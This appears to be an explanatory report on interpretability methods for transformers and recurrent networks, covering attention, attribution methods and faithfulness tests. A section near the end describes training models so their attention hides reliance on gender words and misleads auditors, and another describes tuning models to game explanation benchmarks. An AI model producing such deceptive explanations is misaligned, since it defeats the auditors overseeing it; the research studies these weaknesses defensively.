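# Explaining neural networks from the inside: attention weights, internal signals and interactive tools

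## How attention works and what an explanation claims

A model-internal explanation uses quantities a neural network computed while producing an output to explain why it gave that output. Most such explanations concern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, produces a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for each input text, and the table looks much like a record of which words mattered. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is Attention Explanation?* how researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the numbers can be read that way. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the numbers are computed and what an explanation based on them would claim.

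### From text to hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Words can be split in odd ways. In the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), "Ralph" was one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Any method that scores tokens has to follow these splits.

The network turns each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state; in the 2017 model it was 512 numbers long. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position on its own. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a hidden state is therefore the sum of the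 original token vector and everything that earlier layers added at that position, including information from other tokens. Finally, a language model converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

### One attention head, with numbers

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer that move information between positions. It multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For the position that is to receive information, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every position's key (multiply matching entries, add up the products) and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. The result is the attention score for the pair. A function known as the softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total,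 which gives the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, with these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For three tokens and keys of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 model, the dot products might be 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

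Without the division, the first token would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero, which makes training difficult.

A token's weight depends on the other tokens present. Deleting the first token changes the weights of the second and third to 0.73 and 0.27, although their scores are still 1 and 0. Models that write text from left to right also set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

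### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head's output depends on the tokens' values as well as their weights. For simplicity, suppose the values of the three tokens are the single numbers 1, 0 and 10. Their contributions to the output are then 0.67, 0 and 0.90, so the token with the smallest weight contributes the most.

Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head's computation into two parts. The query-key part, the product of the head's query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The output-value part, the product of its value and output matrices, determines what the head writes at the receiving position once it attends somewhere. They illustrate the split with an error it causes in a small model. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" attends back to "keep" from "in" and from "at", but what it writes depends only on "keep", so it also promotes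 "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

This separation lets researchers record a model's attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second. In a transformer made only of attention layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the tokens, so each token's contribution is easy to read off. Ordinary transformers also have feed-forward layers, where Elhage and colleagues report much less success. Freezing the weights also does not explain why a head attended where it did.

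The 2017 model also had many heads, with eight in each attention block and 144 in all, counting the two blocks in each decoder layer. For a text of 100 tokens, a single encoder head produces 10,000 weights. The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so one head can reinforce or cancel another, and a single head may be the wrong unit to explain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the right computation is known in advance. The heads need not divide the factors between them, because the task constrains only their combined contribution. This controlled setting is quite different from a language model, but the result is a reason to be careful with claims of the form "this head does X".

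### Internal and external methods

An internal method reads or weights quantities computed inside the network, such as attention weights or hidden states. An external attribution method treats the network as one function and scores pieces of the input by removing, changing or differentiating them. Five external methods come up constantly:

- Leave-one-out removes or masks one token, runs the model again, and takes the change in the output as the token's score. This is an ablation, the kind of intervention that takes something away or puts a neutral value in its place.
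- The gradient measures how fast the output would move if an input value changed very slightly.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each sum by the distance that the input value moved.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs the model on many copies of the input with random pieces missing and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original.
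- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores a piece of the input by the average change in the output when it joins a subset of the other pieces, over all subsets. With 20 tokens there are about a million subsets, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

Integrated gradients exists because plain gradients can miss an obvious cause. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it alone produced the rise. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients between 0 and 2, including those where the function rises, and so gives the input the full credit of 1.

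The methods give different scores when inputs act jointly. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers goes from 0 to 1 when its input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits all of this increase to the first number, while the Shapley rule behind SHAP credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 1, because resetting either one to zero brings the output back to zero. All three results are calculated correctly. The scores differ because neither number raises the output without the other, and the methods have different rules for turning that joint effect into separate scores.

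Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each method must define, for example, what it means for part of the input to be absent, or which baseline to compare the input with. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method and baseline produced it.

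The border between internal and external methods is blurred. Software computes gradients by working backwards through every layer, yet two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradients, however different they are inside. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, and it makes a reasonable working test for whether a method is external. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP has the property. Two older techniques, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack it. They also work backwards layer by layer, but they use finite differences in place of gradients, and their scores can change with the network's internal structure. But one variant of SHAP, Deep SHAP, also builds its approximation from the network's components.

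Sundararajan and colleagues require any attribution method to be implementation invariant, meaning that two networks that behave identically should get identical explanations. Internal methods are deliberately designed without this property. That is a defect for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input, but it suits someone who wants to know how the network computed the output, since identical behaviour can come from different computations. Both readers could use the same explanation if models that always agree also always reasoned alike. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) finds this assumption in much of the evaluation literature, but it seems doubtful as a general rule. A network with spare capacity can compute the same function with different parameters, and while some of the differences are trivial (the same neurons in another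 order), nothing guarantees that all of them are.

### "Feature" and "interaction"

Two words cause trouble because the literature uses each of them for two things.

An input feature is a piece of the input that can receive a score, such as a token or an image patch. A learned feature is a direction in a hidden state that is active for a recognisable kind of content. Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose. The difference matters in an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, where a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of present or absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them, but a learned feature for sepia could explain it if the network had one.

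"Interaction" is a more confusing term because it has two meanings. In writing on attention, two tokens interact when the query at one position matches the key at another, which produces a high attention score. In writing on attribution, an interaction is what remains of the joint effect of two or more input features after subtracting their separate effects. For the smaller-of-two-numbers function, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is 1, so the entire joint effect is interaction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking in which a claim mentions "the USA" and the evidence mentions "California", and the pair may matter to the verdict in a way that neither word does alone.

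People probably confuse the two kinds of interaction because both fit into a square table with one row and one column per token. A head can attend strongly from "USA" to "California" but write almost nothing, so the match has little effect on the output. Two tokens can also interact without any attention between them, when a third position collects information from both and the feed-forward part combines it. From here on, this report uses "interaction" only in the attribution sense and calls the other kind a "query-key match".

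### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two. Their main example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

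Better decisions by users also don't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't work either, because they would already have to understand the model to judge it.

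A heatmap can be treated as a claim about which tokens mattered. If the claim is right, removing the marked tokens should change the output, and removing the unmarked ones should not. Heatmaps rarely pass such tests completely, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than searching for one that is always faithful. In practice, faithfulness can also conflict with agreement with human annotators. When Sun compared several kinds of highlighted explanation, those that linked pairs of text spans did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between this agreement and one of the standard removal tests.

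### The order of work

It helps to write down the question before explaining a prediction, because "which words does this output depend on?" and "which head carried the information?" need different evidence. The question determines whether to examine attention weights, hidden states, learned features, or nothing inside the network. Internal signals are separate for each head and layer, so the next step is to turn them into scores a person can understand. Scores for single tokens don't show joint effects, so it is necessary to check for interactions before trusting the ranking.

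An interactive tool is most useful after that, when there is a specific suspicion about a head or a feature and an intervention that could disprove it. Someone who starts by browsing thousands of attention patterns will eventually find one that looks meaningful. Users should see a heatmap last, and it must be tested before then because a user such as the judge has no way to test it.

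## Stating the question and choosing the test

Suppose a model reads the review "The acting is good but the plot is dull" and labels it negative with a probability of 0.9. Saying that the model relied on "dull" could mean that the label would change if "clever" replaced "dull", that the probability would fall without the word, or that no other word has a larger effect. One of these claims can be true when another is false. If removing "dull" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word had an effect, but the label stays negative.

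A testable claim specifies the output to measure, the change to make and the expected result. For example, one could claim that replacing "dull" with "clever" will bring the probability of "negative" below 0.5. If the probability stays at 0.7, the claim is wrong, even if the heatmap looks sensible. Testing a claim about an attention head requires intervening on that head rather than on the input, and testing whether heatmaps help people requires a study with people.

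It's best to choose the test before anyone sees a heatmap. Some token always gets the highest score, and people can usually think of a reason why it should. The test also involves choices, such as how many words to remove and what to replace them with. Someone who makes these choices afterwards can pick the combination that favours the heatmap they like.

In practice, many people skip the test. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which checks plausibility. The sample is small, but the results fit the paper's complaint that the field developed methods before it had clear objectives and falsifiable claims.

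### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only those

Two common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

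$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the tokens ranked most important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the probability rose when those tokens were removed.

Both depend on how many tokens count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose a model labels a 100-token review negative with a probability of 0.90. Removing the 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 highest-scored tokens might lower the probability to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. The drops of 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50 average 0.254. But the formula in *ERASER* starts from a step 0. If no tokens are removed at that step, its drop is zero and the sum of 1.27 is divided by six, which gives 0.212. Two programs can therefore report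 different scores for the same explanation, depending on whether they count step 0.

A score of 0.25 can be good or poor depending on the model and the data, so it should be compared with the result for random scores. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments with a BERT-based classifier, attention weights scored 0.129 on film reviews, against 0.058 for random scores. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, they scored 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME scored 0.212.

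A low comprehensiveness score doesn't always mean the explanation picked the wrong words. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", either of which is enough for a negative label, and the explanation picks only one. Removing that word changes almost nothing, but keeping only that word still gives the same label, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. It therefore makes sense to report both scores.

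A deletion curve uses the same idea in finer steps. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, remove tokens 5% at a time, highest scores first, and record how often the model's label flips. If $F_k$ is the share of texts whose label has flipped after step $k$, the area under the curve over $n$ steps is roughly

$$\text{area}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_k$$

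A higher area is better here. Other papers plot the probability of the original label, in which case a lower area is better.

Results vary a lot between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.169 on IMDb film reviews, slightly worse than the 0.177 for random scores. On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, it did better than random scores, with 0.285 against 0.229. A method that passes on one kind of text may do no better than chance on another, so the test should use texts like the ones that need explaining.

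### Randomising the model's weights

A test can also leave the input alone and damage the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. The weights hold whatever the network learned in training, so a heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't be showing what the network learned. The paper randomises all the weights, one layer after another until the whole network is random, or a single layer while the rest stay as they were.

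The usual way to compare the two heatmaps is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ tokens without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two heatmaps, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value near 1 is a failure, because it means the ranking barely changed, and a value near 0 is a pass. A second version of the check uses a model trained on shuffled labels for the comparison.

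The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two techniques for highlighting parts of images, do not depend on the model's weights or training data. Their heatmaps can look convincing because they trace edges, which are in the image whatever the model has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to HiT, a transformer-based image classifier, and found low similarity between the original and randomised maps.

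Passing the check is weak evidence, however, because a method that draws new random scores every time would pass too. Many real methods also seem to pass it easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. For integrated gradients on an image classifier, the correlation was already close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

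Failing the check can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that each contain a digit and a shape, with one model trained to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained models looked different from its maps for a random model. Its earlier failure was therefore partly due to the images used. The check can rule out a method whose maps don't depend on the model for the data at hand, but it can't rank the methods that remain.

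### Masked text is unlike the training data

A more basic problem with the removal tests is that a text with holes or mask tokens may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output can change because the word is missing or because the text is strange.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token and measures how the output changes. But the training data contained no masks, so they don't determine what the model should output for one. That output, and the importance score calculated from it, will depend on factors such as the model's earlier training and its random starting weights. Training the model on masked texts would add masks to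 the training data, but it would also produce a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Since masked texts are recognisable, someone can also build a model that treats them differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tries this with a detector for the altered inputs. On a dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention weights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores, while the F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence if the person reporting it could have tuned the model for the test.

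### Controlling for the number of words kept

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, are softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, meant to reduce this problem. They don't use a cut-off. For Soft-NS, each token's vector survives with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, and otherwise becomes zero. For Soft-NC, it survives with a probability of $1-s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every vector is zero. Then

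$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that the expected number of surviving tokens in Soft-NS is the sum of the scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.8 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.6. The first will tend to look better because the model has more text to work with.

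This has a large effect in practice. With Llama on IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, the second-best result of eight. DeepLIFT kept 20 words and got 0.087, while attention weights kept 17 and got 0.052. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, kept 62 and got the best result, 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each heatmap so that the average becomes a fixed value $\pi$:

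$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

In the example above, an exponent of about 0.305 turns the second method's scores into 0.69, 0.61 and 0.50. These also sum to 1.8, so both methods keep the same amount of text. The exponent changes the gaps between the scores but not their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each value, and use the area under the resulting curve.

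They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification and two text-generation datasets. On the corrected sufficiency test, random scores fell to last place on average for both models. For Llama, random scores got 0.427, while the real methods got between 0.459 and 0.505. The real methods' results are too close for their ranking to mean much.

The corrected comprehensiveness test is less reassuring, because for Llama, random scores averaged 0.779 and attention weights 0.768. Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919, but its lead depends on BoolQ, where values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55 and attention weights about 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by its performance on the same metrics, while most of the other methods ran with default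 settings. I think the correction is more convincing than the case for the new method. Even with the correction, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when more than half of the words remained, and texts with zeroed vectors are still unnatural.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test with the attention weights frozen at their original values. This version measures what a word's content contributed given where the heads originally attended. In the ordinary version, the heads can attend elsewhere once words are missing, so the result also includes how the model adapts.

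### Checking whether a positive score means a positive effect

All of these tests can miss a word that matters a great deal but counts against the model's answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model answers that a girl in a picture is eating a donut. Removing the tenth of the image with the most attention raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.12, which means that region had counted against it.

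Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and measures the drop in confidence in the predicted answer $\hat{y}$:

$$C=f(x)_{\hat{y}}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the score is positive and $C$ is negative, or the other way round, the explanation is a violation. Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine methods, eight model designs and nine datasets, and averaged over three ways of removing a token to limit the effect of unnatural inputs. The share of violations was:

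| Method | Older attention models | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × size of the value vector | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | – | 0.461 |
| Attention rollout (attention combined across layers) | – | 0.434 |
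| Relevance × attention gradient, all layers | – | 0.265 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 0.212 |

Every method had some violations. On transformers, raw attention did about as badly as random scores, input × gradient did worse, and even the best method got the direction wrong for about one text in five. The transformer results cover only VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models that answer questions about images, so the exact numbers may not hold for current language models.

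Liu and colleagues attribute much of raw attention's failure to its weights never being negative, which means they can't mark a word that counts against the answer. Their own figures only partly support this. On a visual question-answering dataset, multiplying attention by its gradient cut violations from 0.40 to 0.06. Using only the gradient's sign gave 0.27, and using only its size gave 0.25. Like raw attention, the size-only version never produces a negative score, yet it helped about as much as the sign-only version. So the gradient also helps by changing which token ranks highest.

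How serious a violation is depends on what the heatmap is taken to show. If it is only supposed to show which words had an effect, a violation doesn't refute it. But a violation does refute it if readers take the highlighted words to be reasons for the answer, as most people probably do.

### Faithfulness as two conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these problems into a definition. On their account, scores are faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. There are two conditions:

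- Agreement: the scores predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change predicted from the scores and $\Delta\ell$ the change observed, then $|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$. Here $\ell$ is the model's score for an output token before the softmax.
- Validity: the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the kind of altered input that the interventions produce.

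If "dull" has a score of 1.2, "thin" has a score of 0.5, and the scores are meant to add up, removing both words should produce a drop of 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.2, an observed drop of 1.6 agrees with the scores, but a drop of 0.9 doesn't.

The prediction has to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. Removing the same token again would only repeat the measurement that produced its leave-one-out score, but removing two tokens at once is a real test. For the smaller-of-two-numbers function, the leave-one-out scores are both 1, so they add up to a predicted drop of 2 when both numbers are removed, but the actual drop is 1.

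The validity condition is harder to meet. Most language models learn to predict the next token from intact text, so a removal test on them usually fails this condition even when the scores do well on agreement. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained a model, Steerling-8B, to restore randomly masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. The options are worse for someone who has to explain an existing model. They can fine-tune it with masking and explain the new version, or replace words with others that keep the sentence natural, which at least stays closer to the training data.

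Familiar masks can still mislead, because a model that has learned to restore hidden words may guess "dull" from the rest of the review. Masking the word then changes little, even if the model relied on it. The definition also suits the kind of model that Guide Labs builds, but anyone can use the requirement to name the interventions and the tolerance in advance. For film reviews, the note might read: "Replace up to three words with natural alternatives in 200 new reviews. Predict each change by adding the scores, with a tolerance of 0.3. Drop the method if random scores predict the changes equally well."

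## What raw attention weights show

Attention weights are the easiest internal signal to collect, because the model computes them anyway. The usual way to present them is to colour each input word according to its weight. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a film review that a model rates as negative. The highlighted word is "waste", from "what a waste of time". The highlighting shows that the word received a high weight, but it doesn't establish that the word produced the rating.

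Such heatmaps are persuasive partly because the weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility. The softmax also exaggerates differences between scores, so often only a few words stand out, as if a person had underlined them. These words tend to make sense, too. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to a prediction, and the judges agreed closely with each other. This is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

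### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Most models in the 2019 debate were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A bidirectional one reads from both ends, so the hidden state for each word also holds information about its neighbours. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, uses the weights to average the hidden states, and passes the average to a classifier.

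Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and on inference between sentences. They first compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

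On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Correlations with leave-one-out were mostly similar or lower. But in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets.

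They then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For the review with "waste", the probability of a positive rating was 0.01, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

The last step of the model shows how this can happen. If $h_t$ is the hidden state for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its weight and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters, the score before it becomes a probability is

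$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

The model's score is a weighted average of one number per word, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of those numbers. If three words have the numbers −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8, the probability stays between 0.008 and 0.012 whatever the attention weights are. Once the recurrent network has spread the negative signal over the whole review, changing which positions get the weight hardly affects the prediction.

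Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In the film review, the new weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

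However, when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights often did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these patients' records are almost enough to diagnose diabetes, so the output changes when the model stops attending to them.

The fixed tolerance of 0.01 also makes the search easier for confident predictions. A change in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 corresponds to a change of 0.7 in the underlying score, while a change from 0.50 to 0.51 corresponds to only 0.04. Some of the alternative weights therefore had a larger effect inside the model than the change in probability suggests.

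### Removing weights in order

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the hidden states with the highest weights matter most to the attention layer. The tasks were classifying Yahoo Answers text by topic and predicting the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In a model that attends to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport can contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

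Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, highest weight first, until the class changed. They compared this order with three others: random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

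This makes sense because the gradient, unlike the weight, also depends on what the hidden state contains. A position can have the largest attention weight and still have no effect if its hidden state contains nothing useful for the decision.

Mixing affected these results too. Without mixing before the attention layer, it took far fewer removals to change the class, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. When mixing was limited to nearby words, the results for models that attend directly to words fell in between. So the results are poor partly because heatmaps print a weight on a single word when the weight belongs to a hidden state that contains much of the text.

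### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. They hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that used the same kind of recurrent network.

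The first test replaces the learned attention weights with uniform ones and retrains the model. On two news datasets, this reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by less than 0.01. The paper excludes both datasets from its later tests because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that change alone. The weights were quite stable for SST, a set of short film reviews. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

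The third test gives fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If weights from the recurrent network improve the simple network's performance, they must contain some information about which words are useful. The fourth test trains a new recurrent network to match the original predictions for the whole dataset while making its attention as different as possible. The table includes the simple network's results with these adversarial weights.

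| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
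| Simple network, weights from the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, while the adversarial ones did much worse on three. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary. But the test shows only that the words it emphasizes are useful to another model. It does not show that the original model relied on them.

Adversarial training replaced the original attention more easily on IMDb, where performance depended less on attention, than on the diabetes records. On IMDb, a network reached a divergence of 0.615 from the original attention without lowering its F1 score, which was 0.905. On the diabetes records, a divergence of 0.646 came with a fall in F1 score to 0.690, slightly below the score with uniform weights.

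### Attention trained to hide words

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) examines how someone who wants to mislead could manipulate attention weights. The researchers used models that classified short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Most of the surgeons in the training data were men, so words such as "she" and "Mr" helped the models tell the two groups apart. The researchers trained the models to give these words almost no attention while still classifying accurately.

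In a recurrent network, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to less than 0.01%, while accuracy went from 96.4% to 96.7%. Without these words in the input, accuracy was 93.3%. In BERT, a transformer from 2018, average attention on gender words also fell, from 13.9% to below 0.001%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Without the words, BERT's accuracy was 95.0%.

The simpler models compensated for the low weights in two ways. On a related task, identifying gender from pronouns, a recurrent network still classified more than 99% of texts correctly after the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero, because neighbouring hidden states already contained the information. A model that didn't mix information between neighbouring words instead produced larger vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights.

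Pruthi and colleagues showed heatmaps from the biography classifiers to three graduate students. With the original attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model still used gender. The students rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 for the originals. Three people are too few to estimate reliably how often manipulated attention would mislead people, but the accuracy figures already show that an auditor can't treat low attention as proof that a model ignores a word.

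Moving attention away from relevant words sometimes reduced accuracy. On film reviews followed by an irrelevant sentence, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% when attention was moved away from the review, whereas BERT's stayed above 90%. Ordinary training also doesn't specifically reward a model for hiding which words it uses. These results therefore weaken attention as evidence most when the developer has an interest in the outcome.

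### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", one heatmap could highlight "dull" and another "boring", and both could be right. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, though they think a model should then highlight every such word.

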